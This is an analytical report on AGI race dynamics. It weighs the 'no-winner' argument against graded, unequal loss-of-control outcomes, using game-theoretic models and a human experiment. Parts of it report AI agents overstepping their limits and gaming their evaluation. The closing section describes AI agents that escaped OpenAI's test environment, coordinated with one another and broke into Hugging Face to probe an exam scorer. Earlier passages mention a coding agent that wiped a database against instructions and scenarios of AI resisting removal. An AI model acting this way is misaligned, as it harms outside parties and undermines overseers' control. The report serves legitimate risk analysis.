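# Partial alignment failure and unequal harm: does an AGI race really have no winner?

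## The no-winner argument and the outcomes it leaves out

The no-winner argument holds that no state can win a race to build the most capable AI, because a system that escaped its builder's control would ruin both the builder and its rivals. The argument became sharper in 2024, as the case for racing gained support in American politics. That November, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had already written that states with superintelligence would dominate states without it.

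Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at nearly all mental work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them at it. Alignment means that an AI system pursues what its developers or users intend. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop a system. Poor alignment need not lead to loss of control, because a company might keep a badly aligned system in check by limiting what it can access. A well aligned system might need few such limits. The "owner" of a system is the state or company that builds and runs it.

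### The premises

The physicist Max Tegmark called the contest to build AGI a "suicide race". An arms race leaves the winner ahead of the loser, he reasoned, but a suicide race ends in disaster for both, whoever finishes first. He argued that engineers are closer to building AGI than to aligning or controlling it, and that a race between the United States and China would push both to skimp on safety.

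Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They start from the racers' own assumptions that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. A decisive advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals, which in practice means defeating even a nuclear power's ability to retaliate. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who accepts these assumptions should fear the race because it risks war between great powers, the concentration of power in the hands of whoever commands the system, and loss of control, which is the danger the no-winner argument rests on.

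Put together, the two versions come to something like this:

1. If one state races for AGI or superintelligence, its rival will race too.
2. Racing states neglect alignment and control, so a system powerful enough to win the race is likely to arrive before the means of controlling it.
3. The owner of such a system therefore runs a serious risk of losing control of it.
4. A loss of control is total and strikes all states equally. The system destroys or disempowers owner and rival alike, for good.
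5. States value their own survival above anything they could gain by finishing first.
6. So finishing first is not winning, and every state does better if nobody finishes.

Tegmark relies more heavily on the third premise than Katzke and Futerman do in their later paper. He thinks it very unlikely that anyone will solve the control problem in time if development rushes ahead. If he is right, a government has reason to forbid uncontrollable AGI at home whatever its rival does. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a solution is, so they reach a weaker conclusion, that a state will hold back if it trusts the other to do the same.

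One of their examples shows why trust matters. The United States is close to building superintelligence and thinks it has a 90 percent chance of controlling the system and a 10 percent chance of a failure that threatens human survival. If it abstains, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build the system instead. China would then either lose control or gain a decisive advantage, and they treat these two outcomes as equally bad. Ten percent is less than 20, so a state that cares only about survival would build the system. They propose verification as the remedy. Once the United States can confirm that China is not building, the 20 percent risk disappears and only the risk of its own project remains.

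So even a state that fully accepts the fourth premise may decide to race if it fears its rival enough. But the example's scale of outcomes is coarse. It ranks a country at the mercy of an adversary equally with a country in an extinct world, because it counts both as having failed to survive. Tegmark would rank them differently, since he remarks that a company that loses the race is clearly better off if its competitor keeps control of AGI than if unaligned machines take over. The scale also leaves out a country that loses control of a system for a month, suffers badly and then shuts it down.

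The fourth premise removes it. The first three concern how likely a failure is, and the fifth concerns what states want. Only the fourth describes the failure itself, and it allows for just one kind. It claims both that the harm is total, meaning nobody contains it or recovers, and that the harm is equal, meaning it makes no difference whose system failed. These claims are easy to confuse, but either could be true without the other. A worldwide breakdown of computer networks that engineers repair within a year would be roughly equal but not total. A disaster that permanently wrecked one country but not its rival would be total for that country and very unequal.

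Including these outcomes does not consistently help one side of the debate. If owners can recover from most failures, racing is less reckless than the no-winner argument implies. If the damage falls mainly on the owner, a state might do better to stay behind and let its rival make the mistake. If it falls mainly on others, the owner has less reason to be careful than either version assumes. These outcomes also weaken the fifth premise. Katzke and Futerman assume that states seek security and do not want to expand, but even such a state may feel safer when an accident weakens a rival. That would be a relative gain, an improvement in one state's position compared with another's, which can occur even when both are worse off than before.

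### Degrees of lost control

*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect uncontrolled AI, traces the all-or-nothing picture to foundational work in AI safety such as Stuart Russell's (2019). In that literature, a sufficiently capable system either remains under human control or puts humanity's existence at risk. Later writers have graded loss of control by severity and considered how it might build up slowly as people hand over more and more decisions. Some grading is hard to avoid because "loss of control" is such a broad term. Bollinger and colleagues point out that it covers both a chatbot that gets round a guardrail and a superintelligent agent that resists shutdown and gathers resources across the world.

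Official definitions of loss of control differ. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes it as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compare the two using a coding agent that wiped a production database after its user had told it to change nothing. On the broadest reading, the European definition covers this episode, but the report's does not, because regaining control was simple. The choice matters for the no-winner argument because anyone who adopts the second definition assumes much of the case for total failure without arguing for it.

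Stix and colleagues set out to replace the single threshold with a scale. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios of lost control in them, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for an estimate of economic cost. Two qualities determine where a scenario falls. Severity is how many people it harms and how badly; persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. On this basis they distinguish three degrees:

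- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience, and people can stop it easily and cheaply.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage or suffering. People can still contain it, though with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control causes harm that is maximal and permanent, with human extinction as the chief example.

Stix and colleagues separate deviation from bounded loss at about $1.4 billion in losses. They adjusted for inflation a $1 billion threshold from the 2011 Strategic National Risk Assessment, led by the U.S. Department of Homeland Security, which used it to decide when a cyberattack on data counted as a national-level event. The wiped database falls far below the line. So does a purchase that OpenAI's agent Operator made without asking, when its user had told it only to find the cheapest option. All 12 scenarios with a dollar estimate lie well above it,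 from about $30 billion to $550 trillion, and the researchers conclude that deviation should not really count as loss of control. Deviation still matters to the question of who wins a race, because the owner carries on after such a small loss. "Partial failure" can therefore cover everything short of strict loss of control, including deviation.

Eight of the 12 scenarios are bounded and four are strict, and all four strict scenarios end in human extinction. In one bounded scenario, Kalra and Boudreaux's "CyberChain Reaction" (2025), an AI system locks human administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow drastically. People eventually take the affected systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow. Another of their scenarios describes AI-caused blackouts that begin in the United States. Stix and colleagues add a further example of bounded loss,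 in which an AI system escalates a military conflict until both sides bomb each other. They expect that in most such cases the devastation would stay within some region and spare much of the world's population.

Eight to four is a count of what people have written, not an estimate of likelihood. Stix and colleagues give no such estimate, and they observe that extinction may be over-represented because it is unusually easy to put a dollar figure on. Because they lacked separate data, they also used the same dollar figure for severity and persistence, so every scenario lies on a single line from small and brief to vast and permanent. Their axes therefore cannot represent a severe but brief failure, which is the kind of event after which a state might recover while its rival pulled ahead.

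The scale also adds up the damage without recording who suffers it, a gap that matters more here. Where a scenario left its location unclear, Stix and colleagues assumed the United States so that they could compare costs. They do discuss who would be harmed by strict loss of control. They think one country could set it off and it would affect every nation similarly and absolutely, so every nation has an interest in preventing the others from causing it. This is the equal-harm claim of the no-winner argument, but they make it only for the strict cases. Nothing in their account implies that a bounded failure would hurt all states alike, and their example of a regional war suggests that it would not.

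Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, come closer to the question of who loses. They criticise the literature for discussing loss of control without first defining control, which they define as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A person or organisation needs to be able to set and revise goals, and it needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting. It also needs enough capacity to deal with whatever disturbs its plans, and the parts of its system must work towards roughly the same ends. Control weakens when any of these conditions fails.

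Control therefore comes in degrees and always belongs to someone. In an example from Chin and colleagues, a delivery driver who steals his truck and its cargo is in control, while his employer has lost control of the delivery. Control can also differ between levels of one organisation. A company that loses one truck can send another, but it may lose control of the whole business if an earthquake stops most of its drivers. Recoverability is part of their account, but not the test of whether control was lost. A driver who skids on a wet road has lost control even if he regains it and arrives safely. The same skid can also end in a fatal crash, after which there is no goal left to recover.

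Applied to a race, this way of thinking splits the question "did humanity lose control?" into several, which may have different answers. A government might lose control of an AI system but keep control of its territory, army and economy. Its rival might lose nothing, or might lose control of its hospitals because of a system it never built. Chin and colleagues also argue that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, since disruption is enough. This weakens the link between failure and takeover that the no-winner argument depends on. However, they do not examine rival states, and they leave for later work situations in which several parties respond to one another.

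### The outcomes in a table

The possible outcomes of a race differ in whether the owner keeps control of its system and in who suffers harm. "Covered" marks the outcomes that the no-winner argument compares.

| Does the owner keep control? | Harm to almost no one | Harm mainly to the owner's own country | Harm mainly to a rival or bystanders | Harm to all states alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Covered: the safe victory that racers hope for | Left out: rulers use obedient AI against their own citizens | Left out: the owner uses obedient AI to dominate other states | Left out: obedient AI serves in a war that ruins both sides |
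| No, but regains it | Left out: a near miss or a cheap repair | Left out: a disaster at home, from which a rival may gain | Left out: damage that lands abroad while the owner escapes lightly | Left out: a worldwide disaster from which states recover |
| No, and never regains it | Left out: a system beyond recall that does little damage | Left out: the lasting ruin of one country | Left out: the lasting ruin of a rival, while the owner survives | Covered: a global catastrophe |

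The argument covers two of the twelve cells, but that count proves little because some cells may be nearly empty. It is hard to picture a system doing lasting ruin to only one country if nobody ever regains control of it, because something would have to stop it at the border. The middle row, which includes all of bounded loss of control and most of deviation, is easier to fill.

The top row needs a qualification, because Katzke and Futerman do discuss obedient AI. They count a rival's decisive advantage among the worst outcomes, and they warn that a victorious American project could end democracy at home. But the no-winner argument itself leaves these outcomes out, because it covers what happens when control fails. Domination, in which AI stays under its owner's control and the owner uses it to subordinate others, is bad for nearly everyone except the owner. An ambitious government could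 therefore regard it as a victory, and the risk of losing control gives such a government a reason not to race only if the loss is likely.

### Why the defenders keep the binary

Defenders of the no-winner argument can accept all of these distinctions and still deny that they matter for a race to superintelligence. In their view, the race makes sense only if the winning system can overcome every rival's armed forces, including nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman argue that a system this powerful would, by definition, threaten the existence of the state that built it if control failed. Containing it would require someone stronger than the system in some respect that matters. But that party could also have resisted the system while it still obeyed its owner, so the owner would never have had a decisive advantage. On this reasoning, a state that builds a weapon no other state can withstand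 cannot count on withstanding it after an accident.

The speed of development strengthens the point. Katzke and Futerman think that a decisive advantage could come only from a very rapid leap in capability. If progress were gradual, rivals would keep up as the technology spread, or they would see defeat approaching and intervene, by force or by espionage, before the leader was out of reach. Anyone racing for a decisive advantage is therefore betting on a sudden leap, which might happen if AI systems took over the work of improving AI. Control would also be hardest to maintain in such a leap, because methods that worked on weaker systems may fail on one that is orders of magnitude more capable, and there would be very little time to invent new ones. The leap needed for a decisive advantage would thus make losing control both more likely and more harmful.

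Partial failures might not reassure the defenders either. Stix and colleagues warn that one degree of loss can cascade into another, and that it may be hard to tell when control was lost before the damage appears. An accident that looks contained could be the early stage of an uncontained one. If that is common, the middle row of the table describes stages in a process more than final outcomes.

The argument from the prize is strong for the kind of superintelligence the racers imagine, but much weaker for AGI, which is the subject of Tegmark's version. Katzke and Futerman chose to analyze superintelligence because it is the clearest route to a decisive advantage. With AGI, they say, a state might gain an advantage by spreading the technology through its economy rather than by leading its development. That advantage builds up over years and across thousands of separate uses, any of which can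 fail without causing the others to fail. The argument doesn't show that failures along the way must be total.

Even for superintelligence, the defenders' reasoning questionably assumes that an AI alone would be as powerful as a state together with its AI. A state that overpowers its rivals with AI also relies on its own factories, armies, money and legal authority. A system that breaks away from the state may lose the use of some of these, at least at first, and would have to seize or replace them. Perhaps a superintelligence could do so easily. But the more power the AI loses by breaking away, the more room there is for a failure that the owner survives, or that cripples the owner and leaves a rival in place to benefit.

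## A two-state race model with unequal damage

A government that expects to survive some failures of its own AI, or to gain from some of its rival's, faces a different decision from the one in the no-winner argument. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can help show how the decision changes. In most formal models of an AI race, a disaster hurts every competitor equally, while in a smaller group it hurts only the competitor who caused it. A small change to one recent model covers the cases in between.

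### To race or to pause

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that each choose once between racing towards superintelligence and pausing. The paper, which has not yet been peer reviewed, responds to critics who say that a moratorium is never in a state's own interest. Two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for prohibiting superintelligence until it is safe.

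In this model, a state that "pauses" keeps developing AGI, but slowly and with every precaution. It may still finish first, in which case nothing goes wrong. A state that races is faster but accepts a 15 percent chance of disaster if it wins. Roussel and colleagues chose that figure after looking at surveys of AI researchers. In the largest survey, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10 percent or more.

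Five quantities determine what each state should do:

- Safety, *s*, is the probability that the winner keeps control of its system. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for a state that races.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1, and the loser of a race that ends safely receives 1 − *W*, so at *W* = 1 the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled AI, *C*, uses the same unit. If *C* is 5, a disaster is five times as bad as a safe win is good.
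- The capability gap, Δ, is the front-runner's lead over the laggard.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, measures how loosely capability determines who wins. When it is close to zero, the more capable state almost always finishes first.

If *s* is a state's own safety level and *s′* its rival's, the state's expected utility is:

P(win) × [*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + P(lose) × [*s′*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *s′*)*C*]

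The first bracket covers the races the state wins, safely or not, and the second covers the races its rival wins. The chance of winning follows an S-shaped curve. When both states make the same choice, the front-runner wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). Racing against a rival that pauses has the same effect as an extra 0.15 of capability. With σ at 0.1 and equal capabilities, each state has an even chance if both make the same choice, but if only one races, it wins about 82 percent of the time.

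Both brackets include the full cost *C*, which Roussel and colleagues call public because they think a loss of control threatens developer and rival alike. They also let *C* exceed 1, so that extinction can be far worse than defeat, whereas Katzke and Futerman's example treated the two as equally bad. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) also treats them as equally bad in another race model, but acknowledges that this is probably unrealistic and that correcting it could make racing more tempting, particularly when the risk of doom is low.

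Each state has two thresholds. One is the value of *C* at which pausing becomes its best choice if the rival pauses too; the other is the value at which pausing is best even if the rival races. For equally capable states with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, the formulas put them at about 1.6 and 8.9. The second is so much higher because a state that pauses alone gives up most of its chance of winning and is still exposed to its rival's mistakes. The thresholds divide the possibilities into four "worlds":

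- In Preemption, racing is the only stable outcome. Equally matched states are here when *C* is below 1.6.
- In Trust, each state wants to pause if it expects the other to pause, and to race if it expects a race. Equal states are here between 1.6 and 8.9.
- In Safe Harmony, both pause.
- In Subversion, the front-runner pauses while the laggard races in the hope of overtaking it. This takes a clear lead. With a gap of 0.2, which gives the front-runner an 88 percent chance when both act alike, it covers values of *C* from about 1.4 to 3.6.

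So a moratorium can serve a state's interest if the state thinks a disaster would be bad enough. Roussel and colleagues believe that governments are moving toward this view, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes founded since 2023. These are decent evidence of growing concern, but they don't show what value any government assigns to *C*.

The thresholds are sensitive to the model's parameters. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the thresholds for equal states from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formula somebody always wins, so σ works as noise in the contest. They also use the same value, 0.15, for both the risk of disaster and the speed gained by accepting it. The thresholds are much more useful for comparing situations than for predicting what a government will do.

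### Who pays in other models

The assumption of equal damage goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016), the first well-known model of an AI race. Several teams compete, and each chooses how much safety to give up for speed. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody.

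When a rival wins safely, a team receives 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity". A team with zero enmity does not mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 finds a rival's safe win exactly as bad as a disaster. Enmity plays the same role as *W* in the later model. Roussel and colleagues add the possibility of a disaster that is worse than losing to the most hated rival.

Enmity strongly affects safety. Suppose two teams do not know how capable either of them is, and full safety sets a team back by as much as the difference in capability between the weakest and the strongest possible team. At an enmity of 1, Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives a safety level of one half, so half of all races end in disaster. At an enmity of 0.5, both teams choose full safety. If the teams at an enmity of 1 learn each other's capabilities, the average risk rises to two thirds, because a leader with a rival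 close behind skimps on safety to stay ahead.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, build on the same model and note that it could describe not only extinction but also widespread damage to infrastructure from which society eventually recovers. The payoffs would still require every firm to lose equally, which they think could happen if the accident led to a complete ban on the technology. In that case, the loss would spread to every firm through regulation rather than through the accident itself.

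*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models the same kind of disaster but lets competitors adjust their speed as they go. Two firms risk losing all future profits whenever the more advanced one gets ahead of a slowly rising safety threshold. At low risk, only racing is an equilibrium, meaning a combination of choices from which neither firm gains by departing alone. At intermediate risk the firms may either race or hold back, and at high risk racing is no longer an equilibrium. These three ranges of risk resemble Preemption, Trust and Safe Harmony, which suggests that the pattern does not depend on the one-off choice in Roussel and colleagues' model. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while.

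Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, draws a much more pessimistic conclusion from equal damage. In his model, a player compares deploying AGI first with letting its rival do so. If the rival's system is just as likely to fail, and its failure would harm the player just as much, the expected harm from disaster is the same either way, so a worse disaster does not deter deployment. Tan expects smaller disasters to have little effect on the race either, since the benefit of winning remains.

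His result seems to contradict the claim that a large *C* leads states to pause. The two models differ on whether one state's restraint makes a disaster less likely. In Tan's model, the rival will deploy anyway, so waiting changes only who causes the disaster. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that pauses alone still wins 18 percent of the time, and the world is safe in those cases, so its restraint reduces the overall chance of disaster from 15 to about 12 percent. Because this reduction is small, *C* has to reach 8.9 before pausing alone makes sense.

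Other models assume the opposite, that a setback harms only the player who ignored safety. In *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), players who ignore safety move faster but risk a setback that wipes out their gains. Players copy whichever strategies do well, and when the prize is close, unsafe behaviour can spread and leave everyone worse off. For a speed advantage of 50 percent, this happens when the risk of a setback is between 33 and 78 percent. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) makes the same assumption and finds less unsafe behaviour when a few players have many more connections than the rest.

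In a supplement, Han and colleagues let a reckless player's setback also wipe out a share of the careful player's gains, from none to all. In a short race this changes little, because a careful player who faces a reckless one would lose the prize anyway. In a long race it encourages recklessness, because being careful gives less protection from other players' accidents. Under their formula, with standard values and no monitoring, players who begin safely and then copy their opponent do better than reckless ones once the risk of a setback passes 25 percent, if only the reckless player bears the loss. That threshold rises to 50 percent if the careful player loses everything too.

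### Adding a spillover share

Tan leaves unequal costs of ruin to future research, and Roussel and colleagues do not consider them. The extension that follows is this report's own. It keeps the race as Roussel and colleagues describe it and changes only what happens when the rival wins and its AI fails. The state then suffers *fC* instead of *C*. The spillover share, *f*, is the fraction of the owner's damage that the other state also suffers. It is 0 if the damage stays at home and 1 if both suffer equally. The state may also receive a relative gain, *G*, from the weakening of its rival, measured in the same unit as a safe win. Its expected utility becomes:

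P(win) × [*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + P(lose) × [*s′*(1 − *W*) + (1 − *s′*)(*G* − *fC*)]

Setting *f* = 1 and *G* = 0 gives the original model. The values of *f* and *G* don't matter when the rival pauses, because a rival that pauses never loses control. The threshold for joining a mutual pause therefore stays at about 1.6 for equal states.

Against a racing rival the calculation is different. Let *P* be the state's chance of winning if both race, and *Q* its chance if it pauses alone. Let *R* stand for what it can expect when the racing rival wins, which is *s*(1 − *W*) + (1 − *s*)(*G* − *fC*). Pausing is at least as good as racing when:

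*Q* + (1 − *Q*)*R* ≥ *P*[*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + (1 − *P*)*R*

Dividing by *P*, writing *r* for *Q*/*P*, and collecting the terms in *C* gives the threshold:

*C* ≥ [(1 − *r*)(*sW*/(1 − *s*) − *G*) − *r*] / [1 − (1 − *r*)*f*]

For equal states with *s* = 0.85 and σ = 0.1, pausing alone cuts a state's chance of winning from 50 to 18 percent, so *r* is about 0.36. With *W* = 1 and *G* = 0, the threshold is 8.9 when both states suffer equally. It falls to 4.7 when the other state suffers half as much as the one that caused the damage, and to 3.2 when the other state suffers none.

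Pausing reduces a state's risk of disaster much more when each state suffers only from its own failures than when damage affects both. If damage affects both, a state that races against a racing rival has a 15 percent chance of suffering a disaster, and pausing lowers it only to 12 percent. If each state suffers only from its own failures, the risk while racing is 7.5 percent, because the state wins half the time, and pausing removes that risk entirely. Pausing causes the same large drop in the state's chance of winning in both cases.

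The following payoffs are for equal states with *W* = 1, *G* = 0 and a disaster five times as bad as a safe win is good:

| The state's choice | Rival pauses | Rival races, *f* = 1 | Rival races, *f* = 0.5 | Rival races, *f* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.50 | −0.43 | −0.12 | 0.18 |
| Race | 0.08 | −0.33 | −0.14 | 0.05 |

In every column except *f* = 1, the state does better by pausing. If all the damage stays within the state that gambles, neither state has to trust the other, because each would rather let its rival gamble alone than gamble too. The Trust world shrinks from between 1.6 and 8.9 to between 1.6 and 3.2.

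The effect is strongest for a state that is behind. With a capability gap of 0.2, the laggard in the original model would pause against a racing front-runner only if *C* exceeded 16. With purely local damage, that threshold falls to 4. The front-runner's threshold falls only from about 1.4 to 1.0, since it already had a good chance of winning without racing.

Tan's model changes in the same direction. If the follower bears only a share *f* of the ruin, the part it escapes no longer cancels out, and the value at which a player deploys rises by an amount proportional to (1 − *f*) times the cost of ruin. Local damage works like the private liability that Tan wants regulators to impose on whoever deploys unsafe AI.

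It also weakens a common excuse for racing, that a less careful rival will otherwise get there first. Tan calls the extra incentive from this belief the "saviour premium", and it grows with the size of the shared disaster. Suppose a state gives itself a 10 percent chance of disaster and its rival 20 percent. If both would suffer equally from either failure, the state reduces its expected losses by deploying first. At a spillover share of one half, its expected losses are the same whichever state deploys first. Below that share, they are lower if the rival does, even though the rival is more likely to cause a disaster.

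So far the cost of failure, *C*, has stayed fixed. But a partial failure will often be milder as well as more local, and a smaller *C* has the opposite effect, making racing more attractive. In the baseline case, a state facing a *C* of 1 should race whatever its rival does, even if all the damage from its own failure fell on its own people. A safe win in this model means supremacy over a rival great power, so a government that valued supremacy highly might put even an accident costing hundreds of billions of dollars below the threshold of 1.6.

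The two effects can combine in any proportion. A local disaster with a *C* of 4 is enough to make an equal state pause on its own, while a shared one of the same size is not. At a *C* of 2, a state facing purely local damage will join a mutual pause but will race against a racing rival. The same table of thresholds looks different again if winning matters less or the contest is harder to predict:

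| Equal states, *G* = 0 | Rival pauses | Rival races, *f* = 1 | Rival races, *f* = 0.5 | Rival races, *f* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| *W* = 0.5, σ = 0.1 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| *W* = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

The second row matters because defenders of the no-winner argument would doubt the first. They would argue that a system able to overpower every rival could also ruin both states, so *W* = 1 should not be paired with *f* = 0. A less powerful system might plausibly have both a smaller winner's advantage and a smaller spillover share, and the damage needed to justify a pause would then be lower throughout. The model does not determine whether such a system's failures would also do much less damage, which is the harder question.

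The model can also cover failures of different kinds. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes that a single catastrophic outcome can represent a range of outcomes by their expected value. Suppose that nine failures in ten do 1 unit of harm to the owner and none to the rival, while the tenth does 50 units to each. The average harm is 5.9 to the owner and 5 to the rival, so the effective spillover share is about 0.85. The threshold for pausing alone is then about 7, and equal states end up in the Trust world. If all ten failures were mild and local, both would race. A small share of total disasters can therefore matter more than all the other failures, and the no-winner argument keeps much of its force as long as governments believe that some failures would be total disasters and weigh them by the harm they would do.

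An owner may also escape lightly while its system damages others, so that its rival loses more than it does. The formula still works in this case, with *f* above 1. A state that would suffer more from its rival's accidents than from its own has a selfish reason to prefer that any accident be its own, which makes pausing alone harder to justify. For equal states in the baseline case, the threshold rises from 8.9 at *f* = 1 to 68 at *f* = 1.5. Beyond about *f* = 1.57, no loss is large enough to make pausing alone worthwhile.

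### Wanting the rival to fail

When a rival wins safely, a state receives 1 − *W*. When the rival wins and its system fails, the state receives *G* − *fC*. It therefore prefers the failure whenever:

*G* − *fC* > 1 − *W*

This can never happen in the original model, where *f* = 1 and *G* = 0. The left side is then −*C*, which is negative for any positive cost, while 1 − *W* is at least zero. So when damage is equal, every state hopes that if its rival succeeds, it does so safely.

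Armstrong and colleagues noted that an enmity above 1 would describe teams that hate each other so much that they prefer a disaster to a rival's triumph, but they set this case aside as beyond the scope of their paper. When damage is unequal, a team can have this preference without such hatred. In a winner-takes-all race, a rival's safe victory is worth nothing to the loser, so the loser prefers a disaster if its relative gain is larger than the damage that crosses the border. If *C* is 5 and a tenth of the damage spills over, the gain has to exceed 0.5, half the value of a safe win. If nothing spills over, any gain is enough.

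The threshold is higher when the winner's advantage is smaller. When *W* is 0.7, the loser of a safe race still receives 0.3, perhaps through trade or access to the new technology. In the same example, the loser's gain from the rival's failure would have to exceed 0.8. A state has more reason to want its rival's project to go well if it expects to share in the results.

A relative gain also makes it a little easier to stay out of the race. If a rival's failure were worth 0.5 to an equal state and half the damage spilled over, the threshold for pausing alone would fall from 4.7 to 4.3. Only a very large gain would change the structure of the game. With no spillover and *G* above about 2.6, the threshold for pausing alone falls below the one for joining a mutual pause, and between the two thresholds each state would want to do the opposite of what the other did. This would require a rival's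 accident to be worth more than two and a half times as much as winning the race safely, which is hard to believe of a one-off contest.

However, if the runner-up overtook a damaged winner years later, *G* would include the full value of that victory. Roussel and colleagues' model cannot be used to estimate how likely this is, because it has a single round that ends as soon as one state builds superintelligence. They name this as a limitation, since the loser might go on to build its own.

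### How people play

If local damage makes it attractive to let a rival take the risk, people who would suffer all the damage from their own recklessness should be more cautious as the risk rises. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested something close to this in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They paired online participants to play companies developing a technology. In every round, each participant chose between safe and unsafe development.

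A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. The unsafe choice also earned more immediately, earning 2.4 units instead of 1 against a safe opponent and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, or 50 in a tie. But a player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose all earnings from the task. The probability of a setback rose with the fraction of unsafe choices that player had made, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. A setback did not affect the opponent's earnings, so the spillover share was zero.

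Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two predictions, and the data supported neither. Players behaved no more safely with a cap of 90 percent than with one of 60, making unsafe choices at almost the same rate. A separate test of risk tolerance did not predict their choices. Unsafe play was somewhat more common in the 10 percent condition, which the researchers added later, but in regressions on 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, neither of the higher caps had a statistically significant direct effect.

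The opponent's behaviour was a better predictor of unsafe choices. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development just after their opponent had done so. When the two were level and the player's own last choice had been safe, the coefficients imply that the odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high if the opponent's last choice had been unsafe. Players who began with an unsafe choice also tended to make more of them later. The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. After two safe choices, being ahead was associated with less unsafe play, but the result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another.

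The researchers found all of these patterns in exploratory analysis, which they did after their registered predictions had failed. They warn that the patterns are associations and may not show that one player's move caused the other's. Every participant faced a competitor under the same rules, so the experiment cannot show how people would have behaved with less competition.

Still, players who responded to recklessness by being reckless themselves did the opposite of what the extended model implies they should do when damage is local and severe. The experiment's design may partly explain this. A setback took away a player's winnings but could not take them below zero, which corresponds to a *C* of 0 on Roussel and colleagues' scale. The caps changed how likely a loss was but did not make it larger. And because only winners and tied players could suffer a setback, a trailing player could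 use unsafe means to catch up without risk until the two were tied.

Governments differ from these participants in ways that could change the result in either direction. They have advisers, intelligence services and months to deliberate, and they would be risking their citizens' lives and their own hold on power rather than a small payment. This might make them more willing to hold back while a rival takes risks. But a government would also lose far more from defeat than anyone in the experiment did, and a leader who feared conquest might match a rival's risks even more quickly than a stranger playing for 100 units.

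## The 2026 OpenAI agent incidents: contained failures that harmed others

There is little evidence on whether the damage from an AI failure stays with the owner, but two accidents at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 provide some. In both, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks without a person directing each step) left the environment OpenAI had set up for them and broke into computers belonging to others before people regained control. The accidents bear only indirectly on an international race, because the owner was a company rather than a state and neither victim was in a country that competes with the United States.

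### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face, an American company, runs a platform where developers store and share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release caused most of what followed. The models, running as agents, had no permission to use the internet or contact one another.

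OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* dates the agents' escape onto the internet to 8 July and their break-in at Hugging Face to 11–13 July. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI, then spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The counts are approximate because the researchers relied on often unreliable AI tools to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from their report.

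The agents were trying to pass an exam. Many had impossible tasks, and they reasoned that an automatic scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. The researchers concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Most already had the correct answer by then, and OpenAI's scorer did not check how they had obtained it, so the attack did not improve their results.

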